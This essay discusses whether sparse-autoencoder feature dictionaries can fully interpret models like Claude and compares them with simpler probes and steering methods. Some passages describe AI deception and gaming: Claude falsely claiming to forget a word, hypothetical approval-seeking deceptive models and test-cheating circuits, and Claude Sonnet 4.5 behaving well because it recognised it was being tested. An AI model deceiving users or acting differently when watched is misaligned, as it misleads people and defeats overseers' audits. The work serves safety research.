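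Training such a dictionary would take an enormous amount of computation. If an autoencoder has to see each feature a fixed number of times to learn it, a hundred times as many latents need about a hundred times as much data. Training computation grows with the number of latents multiplied by the amount of data, so it would rise about ten-thousandfold. Templeton and colleagues think that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computation than training Claude did, and they conclude that researchers need far more efficient algorithms.

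However, a missing latent doesn't always mean a missing feature. Claude may represent some boroughs, like the San Francisco coffee shops in Olah's estimate, by combining more general features. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The 60% figure therefore measures only the share of boroughs that had their own latent, and the share of Claude's features in the dictionary could be higher or lower.

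### Why nobody would know when to stop

Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features there were and no way of knowing when they had found them all. More computation would not solve the second problem, because an incomplete list can pass every obvious test of completeness.

Explained variance barely changes when a dictionary omits rare features. If a feature is active on one token in a billion, and accounts for a tenth of the activation's squared length when it is, omitting it leaves about one ten-billionth of the variance unexplained. Omitting 100 million such features would leave only about 1% unexplained. The roughly 35% that the Claude dictionaries may have left unexplained also need not consist of missing features. Some of it could come from the L1 penalty, which makes the values of latents too low, and some of it may not be features at all.

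Enlarging the dictionary until no new latents appear is another possible test of completeness, but it can fail in two ways. New latents can keep appearing after the features have run out, because larger dictionaries split old latents into narrower ones. A single San Francisco latent in the smallest Claude dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. New latents can also stop appearing too early, if the remaining features are too rare in the training data. Some "dead" latents may be useful ones for rare features, since a latent that is active on one token in 10 million has a 37% chance of never being active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

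Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then checking how many of the fish in a second catch have marks. One could estimate the number of features in a model the same way, from the overlap between two dictionaries, but the method assumes that all the fish are equally easy to catch. Suppose a model has 1 million common features that appear in both dictionaries and 99 million rare ones that appear in neither. The dictionaries then match perfectly, and the estimated total is 1 million instead of 100 million.

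The London test avoids this problem by checking against a list of boroughs that somebody could write in advance. It doesn't help with unknown unknowns, because no such list exists for them.

At best, a random sample could put an upper bound on how often missing features occur. If 3 billion independently chosen tokens contained no unlisted feature, one could be 95% confident that fewer than one token in a billion contains one. A model that processed 10 trillion similar tokens might still encounter up to 10,000 of them. The bound would not apply to inputs chosen to cause trouble. Researchers also have no reliable way to establish that even one token contains no unlisted feature, since a dictionary can reconstruct an activation perfectly with the wrong latents.

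In Anthropic's July 2024 updates, Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have called superposition the most important problem in the field, and that researchers had since made "very significant progress". He also compared rare features to dark matter, suggesting that they might be the vast majority of features and that those below some frequency might be effectively impossible to find. Both can be true, because researchers can get much better at finding features without coming close to finding them all. But the 2022 definition requires all of them, so by that standard nobody had solved superposition in Claude 3 Sonnet.

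### Understanding each entry

Even with a complete list, someone would have to read through the features. At one minute each, 12 million latents would take about 100 people a year, and a billion would take more than 8,000 people a year. Researchers therefore usually have a language model write the descriptions. If 1% of 12 million descriptions were wrong, there would be 120,000 errors, and any one of them could make a claim about every feature false.

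Olah has reservations about relying on AI for this. If one model checks whether another is safe, people need a reason to trust the checker. He thinks there are probably ways around this, but worries that many would make interpretability fail in the same situations as other safety methods. He also hopes that features come in families, which would leave less to read. For example, some language models seem to have neurons for a particular token in a particular language. Researchers might then understand a whole family through two variables, token and language, although they would still need to check any exceptions.

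The accuracy of a description has two parts. Specificity is how often the concept is present when the latent is active, and sensitivity is how often the latent is active when the concept is present. To measure specificity, Templeton and colleagues chose four latents whose meanings seemed straightforward and had Claude 3 Opus score about 1,000 activations for each. The strongest activations nearly always fitted the description, but weaker ones fitted less well. The Golden Gate Bridge latent was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

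Templeton and colleagues were not too concerned about this, because the strongest activations affect the model most. That is reasonable for explaining what a latent usually does, but less reassuring for ruling something out. A latent could have a second use that shows up only in weak activations, as some neurons in the 2022 toy models did.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because someone first has to find texts that contain the concept. In Anthropic's July 2024 follow-up, researchers had Claude search 160,000 short passages for the same four concepts. The Golden Gate Bridge appeared too rarely to give a usable sample. The latents for the other three concepts didn't perfectly match their descriptions, and there was some evidence that several latents together represent a broad topic. If so, the model may be representing neuroscience even when the "brain sciences" latent is inactive.

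We may also learn little about what a latent does from a description of what activates it. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, it claimed that it had, which is impossible for a transformer. Just before it answered, a latent for inner conflicts and dilemmas was active. When they set this latent to twice its maximum value, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. Twice the maximum is an artificial value, so the experiment doesn't show that the latent normally controls Claude's honesty. But it does suggest that latents relevant to deception can have labels that don't mention it, and someone searching the list for deception would probably have skipped this one.

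### Inputs nobody has tested

Some evidence suggests that descriptions of listed latents hold on unfamiliar inputs. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders only on text, yet the Golden Gate Bridge latent was also active on pictures of the bridge. This doesn't show that the list includes every feature the model uses on pictures. The training text also left out conversations in the format that people use with Claude, so the list might lack features that matter mainly in those conversations.

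A complete list of features might also not show which combinations are dangerous. Suppose a model has one feature for "nobody will check this work" and another for "this test can be passed without doing the task". Neither is harmful alone, and a good programming assistant needs both to find weaknesses in other people's tests. But a circuit could make the model cheat when both are active. Twelve million latents form about 72 trillion pairs, too many to test individually, and the features in many pairs may never be active together in a sample.

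Elhage and colleagues anticipated part of this problem, since they wanted to rule out harmful circuits as well as harmful features. Researchers could look for such circuits in the connections between features without needing inputs that activate them. But many of those connections would be interference weights, and Templeton and colleagues were increasingly worried that these would make circuits hard to understand.

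### Behaviour with no feature of its own

The argument also assumes that harmful behaviour depends on features that someone could recognise on the list. The philosopher Daniel Dennett criticised a similar assumption about minds in his essay *Styles of Mental Representation*. He argued that a system's behaviour can show tacit knowledge that no part of the system explicitly represents.

Suppose a chess program scores a position by adding up the values of the pieces, and chooses its move by searching several moves ahead. It gives up a bishop because its search finds a way to win the opponent's queen afterwards. A spectator would say that the program planned a sacrifice, but its variables are positions, scores and moves, and none of them stands for "sacrifice". Someone could list and understand every variable without finding an entry for this behaviour.

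A model could also deceive people without having a feature for deception. For example, it might predict how much a user will approve of each possible answer and give the answer with the highest predicted approval. It would then say something false whenever a false answer scored highest. Its features might include the content of each answer and the predicted approval, but it would not need one for deceiving people.

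One could reply that the false answer's lead over the true one is itself a feature, because the model's activations determine it. This holds under the broadest definition, which counts any function of the input as a feature. Harmful behaviour then always depends on features, but only because the list contains everything computable from the input, and nobody could finish such a list. Narrower definitions give a more manageable list, but it may not include the behaviour.

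A better reply is that researchers could look for circuits. Someone who understood how the model chose its answers would see that truth played no part in the choice. They would still have to find that circuit and recognise it as dangerous without a feature labelled "deception" to guide them. This may be possible, but it is much harder than checking what a known deception feature connects to.

Olah suggests that the task might be slightly easier if only "deliberate" failures matter, though he finds it very unclear how to define them. Deliberately deceiving someone probably requires a representation of what that person believes, so there should be a relevant feature to find. But this restriction would leave out the approval-seeking model, whose false answers could do just as much harm.

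### Whether the missing features matter

In Anthropic's updates, Olah is optimistic about missing features mainly because they are uncommon and therefore less important. Templeton and colleagues speculate that features might follow Zipf's law, under which the nth most common one occurs about 1/n times as often as the most common. If a model had 1.2 billion features that followed this law, the most common 1%, or 12 million, would account for about 79% of all occurrences.

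Elhage and colleagues say they often imagine an infinite number of features whose importance gradually approaches zero. No finite list could include them all, so a workable standard would probably have to require only the features above some level of importance.

Importance is hard to measure. Frequency is a poor measure for safety, because a feature that detects a secret password might almost never be active and still switch on harmful behaviour. The size of a representation can also be misleading. The best evidence for this comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026.

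For each token in a model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated the direction in activation space that most strongly promotes that token, immediately or later in the text. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts so that the direction would reflect a general tendency to produce the token, not the influence of one context. They call the part of an activation that can be built from a small number of these directions its J-space component. This component accounted for at most 10% of the activations' variance.

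The researchers then tested how much the J-space affects what a model says. To get Claude Sonnet 4.5's representation of a concept, they asked the model about it, recorded the activation just before the answer, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a J-space component, built from 16 of the directions, and a remainder. The J-space component typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they used either the J-space component or the remainder to swap its choice for another item.

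| What they swapped | Typical share of variance | New item among the model's five likeliest answers |
|---|---|---|
| J-space component | 6–7% | 59% of trials |
| Remainder | about 93% | 5% of trials |

They also repeated the swaps of the remainder while holding the relevant J-space values at their original levels. The success rate fell to zero, so the remainder seems to have had its small effect by changing the J-space later in the model.

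The table doesn't compare the two components' ordinary effects, because the researchers scaled both to the same size. At its natural size, the remainder is almost four times as long as the J-space component. In a second experiment, which partly addresses this, the researchers added a concept to the model's activations and asked the model whether it could detect an implanted thought. The remainder rarely led the model to report the concept, even at several times the strength. The J-space's effect on what the model says is also not very surprising, since the researchers chose its directions for their effect on words.

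The remainder matters for other behaviours. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, when researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it still produced fluent, grammatical text and recalled simple facts, but it lost its more complex reasoning. A component's importance therefore depends on the behaviour. In principle, a dictionary could explain 93% of a concept's variance and still miss the part that determines whether the model can report it.

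The J-space suggests another way to get a complete list. A model's vocabulary is finite, so researchers know exactly how many of these directions there are. If deliberate deception always had to pass through the J-space, checking this short list might be more useful than searching for billions of rare features. The researchers report some evidence for this from safety tests, where words such as "manipulation" appeared in the J-space even when the model didn't write them. But they say their method captures the underlying structure only approximately and misses many concepts that have no single token of their own. The evidence also doesn't show that a model needs its J-space to deceive someone.

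### What a partial list can support

An incomplete list is often enough to show that something exists. The secrecy latent is evidence that Claude 3 Sonnet represented secrecy in a way that could affect its behaviour, even if the list missed many other features. Templeton and colleagues caution against inferring much more from such latents, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. We should expect a model trained on many stories about betrayal to represent betrayal. They consider it more informative to ask when these latents are active.

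Partial lists can also support limited claims about what a known behaviour depends on. Suppose researchers have found inputs on which a model lies. They could remove a few listed features while leaving everything else unchanged, including the part of each activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. If the lying stops and the model otherwise works normally, those features were necessary for the lying on the tested inputs, and the unlisted part was not enough to produce it alone. They could also keep the listed features and remove the unlisted part. If the model still lies, its lying on those inputs doesn't depend on the unlisted part.

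Templeton and colleagues did something like the first half of this test. They changed the values of latents but left the reconstruction error in place, so their experiments show that the latents can influence Claude's behaviour but don't rule out that the unlisted part also played a role.

A list of features can support a safety claim only about one behaviour on a stated set of inputs, with a measurement of how much the features leave unexplained. Such a claim could justify using the listed features to monitor or prevent a behaviour that researchers already know about. A claim that the model will never lie would also require ruling out other routes to lying, including rare features that nobody has found and harmful circuits that nobody has recognised.

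## Practical usefulness as the standard

Some researchers think an interpretability method should be judged by whether it helps with a task someone needs done more than simpler tools would. By this standard, a dictionary can succeed even if it lacks most of a model's features, and a complete one fails if it doesn't help anyone do anything better. For example, a probe built on a sparse autoencoder that catches 95% of harmful requests would fail if an ordinary linear probe caught 99% using much less compute.

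Google DeepMind's interpretability team has made the fullest case for this view. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published negative results and announced that the team would give less priority to research on sparse autoencoders. They were unsure whether a model has a definite set of true concepts, but they thought a decent approximation might be enough for some important goals, such as debugging strange behaviour or noticing that a model is faking good conduct. They also argued that if sparse autoencoders were eventually going to help with those goals, the method should already make something new possible.

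In December 2025, Neel Nanda and co-authors developed this into a general approach in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A researcher chooses a goal that matters for safety and then a "proxy task", a measurable task on current models where success would be evidence of progress towards the goal. The researcher then works on the task, trying the simplest methods first. Nanda and co-authors think reconstruction error is a poor proxy because nobody knows how low it has to be for a dictionary to be useful.

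Their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misbehaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a vector for this recognition from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

### Detecting a named concept

Smith and colleagues trained probes to detect prompts in which the user wants something harmful. They expected a probe that used only a few latents to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have less opportunity than an ordinary probe to learn accidental patterns in the training data. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the harmful test prompts used jailbreaks (wording meant to bypass a model's safety training) that the probes had not seen. Some of the harmless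 ones contained harmful text but only asked the model to repeat it in capitals.

The score was AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could fit even the training data. About twenty latents together could, but they did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

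The dictionary lost some of the relevant information. On unfamiliar prompts, a linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions scored 0.048 lower than one trained on the activations, so it ranked about 5% of pairs wrongly, compared with 0.1% for the other probe. Smith and colleagues could not tell how much of the remaining problem was due to poor latents. Harmful intent might also not be a simple combination of a few features, in which case it would have been hard to detect even with a perfect dictionary.

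Results on one task are weak evidence about a method in general. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they picked whichever of five ordinary methods did best on validation data, then tested whether adding probes on 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder latents to the options improved the results. With plenty of balanced data, a latent probe did best on validation data for 14 tasks, but including these probes slightly lowered the average test score.

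Latent probes also did not help on average when there were few training examples or when one answer was much more common than the other. Logistic regression did better than a latent probe when some of the training labels were wrong, and it usually did better on test data that differed from the training data. For example, one latent, labeled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase, even though its label did not specify a language.

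How often latent probes beat ordinary probes depended on how strong the ordinary probes were. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that latent probes won on 2.2% of tasks when they read only the last token, and on 19.6% when they used these highest values while the ordinary probes still read only the last token. When the researchers gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine tokens as well, the latent probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe a repeated pattern in which promising results disappeared once they had tried hard to find a strong baseline.

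### Steering

Steering means changing a model's activations so that its output expresses a chosen concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two layers in each of two Gemma models, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from labels that others had already given to the dictionaries' latents, so each concept nominally had a matching latent. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any rating is zero.

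For steering, prompting the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at steering or at detecting concepts. One of the best detection methods was to subtract the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. This requires labelled examples, but Wu and colleagues had a language model write 144 for each concept, at a total cost of less than a cent. So sparse autoencoders may save very little by not needing labels when someone already knows which concept they want.

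Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that the benchmark was unfair to sparse autoencoders because many of the latents had poor labels. They instead took labels from Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag and on few others, required some evidence that a latent could affect the output, and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as AxBench's figure for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but prompting was still better.

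This is good evidence that poor labels explain part of the earlier failure. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that performance barely fell when they stopped testing whether each latent affects the output. Latents that reliably detected a topic usually also made the model write about it, although a correlation between a latent and a topic does not guarantee this.

The comparison with LoRA is less convincing. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA figure from AxBench, where it was measured on different and often more complicated concepts, and prompting also scored higher on their simpler labels. They also tested only the latents that matched a tag best. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept needs to know whether the dictionary has a good latent for it, and the success of the best 50 is weak evidence of that.

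### Removing an unwanted signal

The best-known practical success of sparse autoencoders is SHIFT, a method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) by Marks and co-authors. They trained a classifier on a language model's activations to tell from a short biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could get every training label right by detecting gender instead of profession.

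To fix the classifier, the researchers found the latents that influenced it most and read examples of text that activated each one. Some latents responded to medical or academic terms. The researchers removed others that responded to "he" or to women's names, which are irrelevant to the task. They measured the result by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

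| Model | Before | After removing latents judged irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 24.4% | 76.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18.2% | 50.0% |

Removing randomly chosen latents made almost no difference, so the improvement came from choosing the right ones. The result for Pythia is impressive, but Gemma's 50% accuracy on the worst group is what guessing would achieve, so SHIFT mostly stopped the classifier from being systematically wrong about that group.

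The same would have been hard to do with neurons, because Marks and co-authors could not interpret the ones that mattered most for this task and so had no basis for deciding which to remove. For their comparison with neurons, they instead used data in which gender and profession varied independently, which they had not needed for SHIFT.

Later work supports the result but suggests that it doesn't require a very good dictionary. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces the human judge with a language model. On average, dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B reached 85% of their final score on this task in the first 10% of training. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) extends the test to Gemma-2-9B. It uses latents from a single layer, selects them with a method that takes less compute, and gets comparable results with fewer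 latents.

A better dictionary can still help. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that autoencoders specialised for a narrow subject raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5% compared with a general one, and that their dictionaries contained relevant latents the general dictionary had missed.

### Finding concepts nobody has named

SHIFT differs from the probing and steering tests because researchers didn't have to specify in advance which concepts the dictionary should find. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this difference explains much of the conflicting evidence. In probing and steering, the researcher names a concept and the method acts on it. In other tasks, the researcher wants to learn which concept matters, and it may be a familiar one. For example, someone studying headlines might not know that surprise predicts clicks.

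One can fit a method directly to examples of a named concept, but when nobody knows the concept, a dictionary provides a long list of candidates to search. Peng and colleagues' clearest example is earlier work in which Movva and co-authors trained a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of texts, selected the latents that best predicted an outcome such as a headline's popularity, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis about what makes headlines popular. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model for ideas or using older topic-finding methods, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

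Imperfect latents do less harm when used to generate hypotheses than when used for detection. After using a latent to form the hypothesis that headlines about protests attract readers, researchers can test it by labeling the headlines directly, without the latent. A false lead wastes some time. But testing cannot reveal a concept that the dictionary lacks, so missing entries do much more harm than incorrect ones when generating hypotheses.

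Dictionaries have also helped researchers discover how models work. Anthropic researchers gave a model the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which it ended with that word. Experiments that changed the activations supported the explanation that the model had planned its rhyme. The researchers used a relative of the sparse autoencoder, but the search worked in the same way. Someone could have trained a probe for "rabbit" instead, but only if they had already thought to look for planning and for that word.

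Smith and colleagues had a more ordinary success with their dictionary, which helped them find a flaw in their data on harmful requests. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to detect question marks, and they found that only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this before training the final probes, so the dictionary contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score, even though the linear probe outperformed it.

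Kantamneni and colleagues used a dictionary's latents to discover that many sentences in a standard grammar dataset were mislabeled. The error rate was 25%, according to a majority vote of three language models. They may not have needed the dictionary, though, because they later found that an ordinary probe trained on the faulty labels also singled out mislabeled sentences. In another dataset, both methods revealed that text written by AI was more likely to end in a full stop. The researchers found this with the ordinary probe by running it on millions of tokens of other text and looking at what activated it most.

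On the grammar data, the latent was more accurate than the ordinary probe for sentences with wrong labels, probably because the probe, unlike the latent's direction, was trained on those labels. Across all the sentences, though, the two were about equally accurate.

Finding unnamed concepts is therefore the best practical use for dictionaries, but there is less evidence that they help with this than that they do poorly on named concepts. Much of the supporting evidence consists of individual discoveries, without a count of how often similar searches found nothing. Peng and colleagues also proposed their distinction between named and unnamed concepts after seeing which tasks had gone well, and they accept that dictionaries may prove useful for named concepts too. Their hypothesis is plausible because it explains why methods that use labelled data should do better when labels are available.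 A better test would compare dictionaries with strong alternatives on many new discovery tasks, as Kantamneni and colleagues did for detection.

### What success on a task shows

A method can be useful without identifying any of a model's features. Prompting was the best way to steer, but we learn nothing from it about how the model represents the concept. SHIFT needs latents that are active on gendered words, but their directions could be quite different from the model's own. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, dictionaries with frozen random directions were almost as good for probing as trained ones.

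The converse is also true, since a correct decomposition can fail to beat a simple probe. In the earlier example with h = f₁ − f₂ and p = 0.01, a ReLU recovered the value of f₁ much better than any linear readout. But if the task is to rank inputs by how likely they are to contain f₁, the two do equally well:

| Reading of f₁ | R² | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear readout | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| ReLU | 0.99 | 0.995 |

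The linear readout gives negative values when only f₂ is present. This lowers its R² but does not hurt the ranking, because inputs without f₁ should rank near the bottom anyway. Someone who compared the readouts before and after unfolding by AUC alone would therefore conclude that unfolding the activation had achieved nothing.

The concept can also depend on more features than a few latents can represent. Suppose a request's harmfulness is the sum of 100 independent features with equal variance. A probe limited to 20 perfectly correct latents can explain only 20% of the variation in harmfulness, while a linear probe on the activations can add up all 100 features with a single direction. The first probe could use every latent, but it would lose the simplicity that was supposed to help it on unfamiliar data. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even the model's true features might give only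 a mild advantage in probing.

Failure on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has the wrong features, but much better evidence that people who need a detector should use something else. The verdict can also change while the dictionary stays the same, as it did when Kantamneni and colleagues improved the ordinary probes. That is reasonable when choosing a tool but would be strange in a definition of solving superposition.

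Practical work also cannot always avoid questions about what a direction represents. Nanda and co-authors mention that the vector for test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it might have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. They doubt this happened, but if it did, the 8% figure would mean something different. Ruling it out would require knowing more about the vector than its effect on the score.

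### A different goal

Supporters of the pragmatic approach treat superposition as one of several reasons why we cannot draw confident conclusions about a model's internals. They ask what can be done anyway, and do not offer another definition of solving superposition. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* lists superposition alongside the errors of current tools, and recommends interpretability as one safeguard among several. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". Nanda and co-authors acknowledge that, strictly speaking, they are giving up on completely reverse-engineering networks, but they do not think that making advanced AI safe depends on it.

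Critics object that this standard abandons the main reason for looking inside a model. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* argues that ambitious work could produce guarantees, such as that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs. Pragmatic work might only make existing safety methods somewhat more effective. Giving up on guarantees would be a serious loss if they were achievable, but even a complete list of features would fall well short of a guarantee, for the reasons given in the previous section. The critics would need to show that some form of ambitious research can produce one.

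*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects for a different reason, arguing that researchers should "commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric". If only the score matters, they have no reason to prefer methods that look inside the model. Nanda and co-authors largely agree, and recommend prompting the model or reading its written reasoning whenever that works. They add that a proxy task can test understanding directly, by checking a prediction that follows from an explanation.

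The harder problem is that judging research by proxy tasks may undervalue work that becomes useful only later. A half-complete dictionary might be no better than a probe for anything people currently want to do. Nanda and co-authors accept that undirected research sometimes leads to the most important discoveries, and want some of the field to continue with it. They suspect researchers already do too much of it because it is enjoyable, though they admit this is hard to judge.

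Some tasks could test completeness directly. Nanda and co-authors praise an experiment in which one group trained a model to have a hidden goal and other researchers, who did not know the goal, tried to discover it. One could extend this by giving a model a hundred hidden properties and counting how many a method finds. A method that found sixty would have a measured failure rate of 40%, at least for properties that researchers can plant. The test would cover only properties that somebody could list in advance, but the people searching for them would not have the list.
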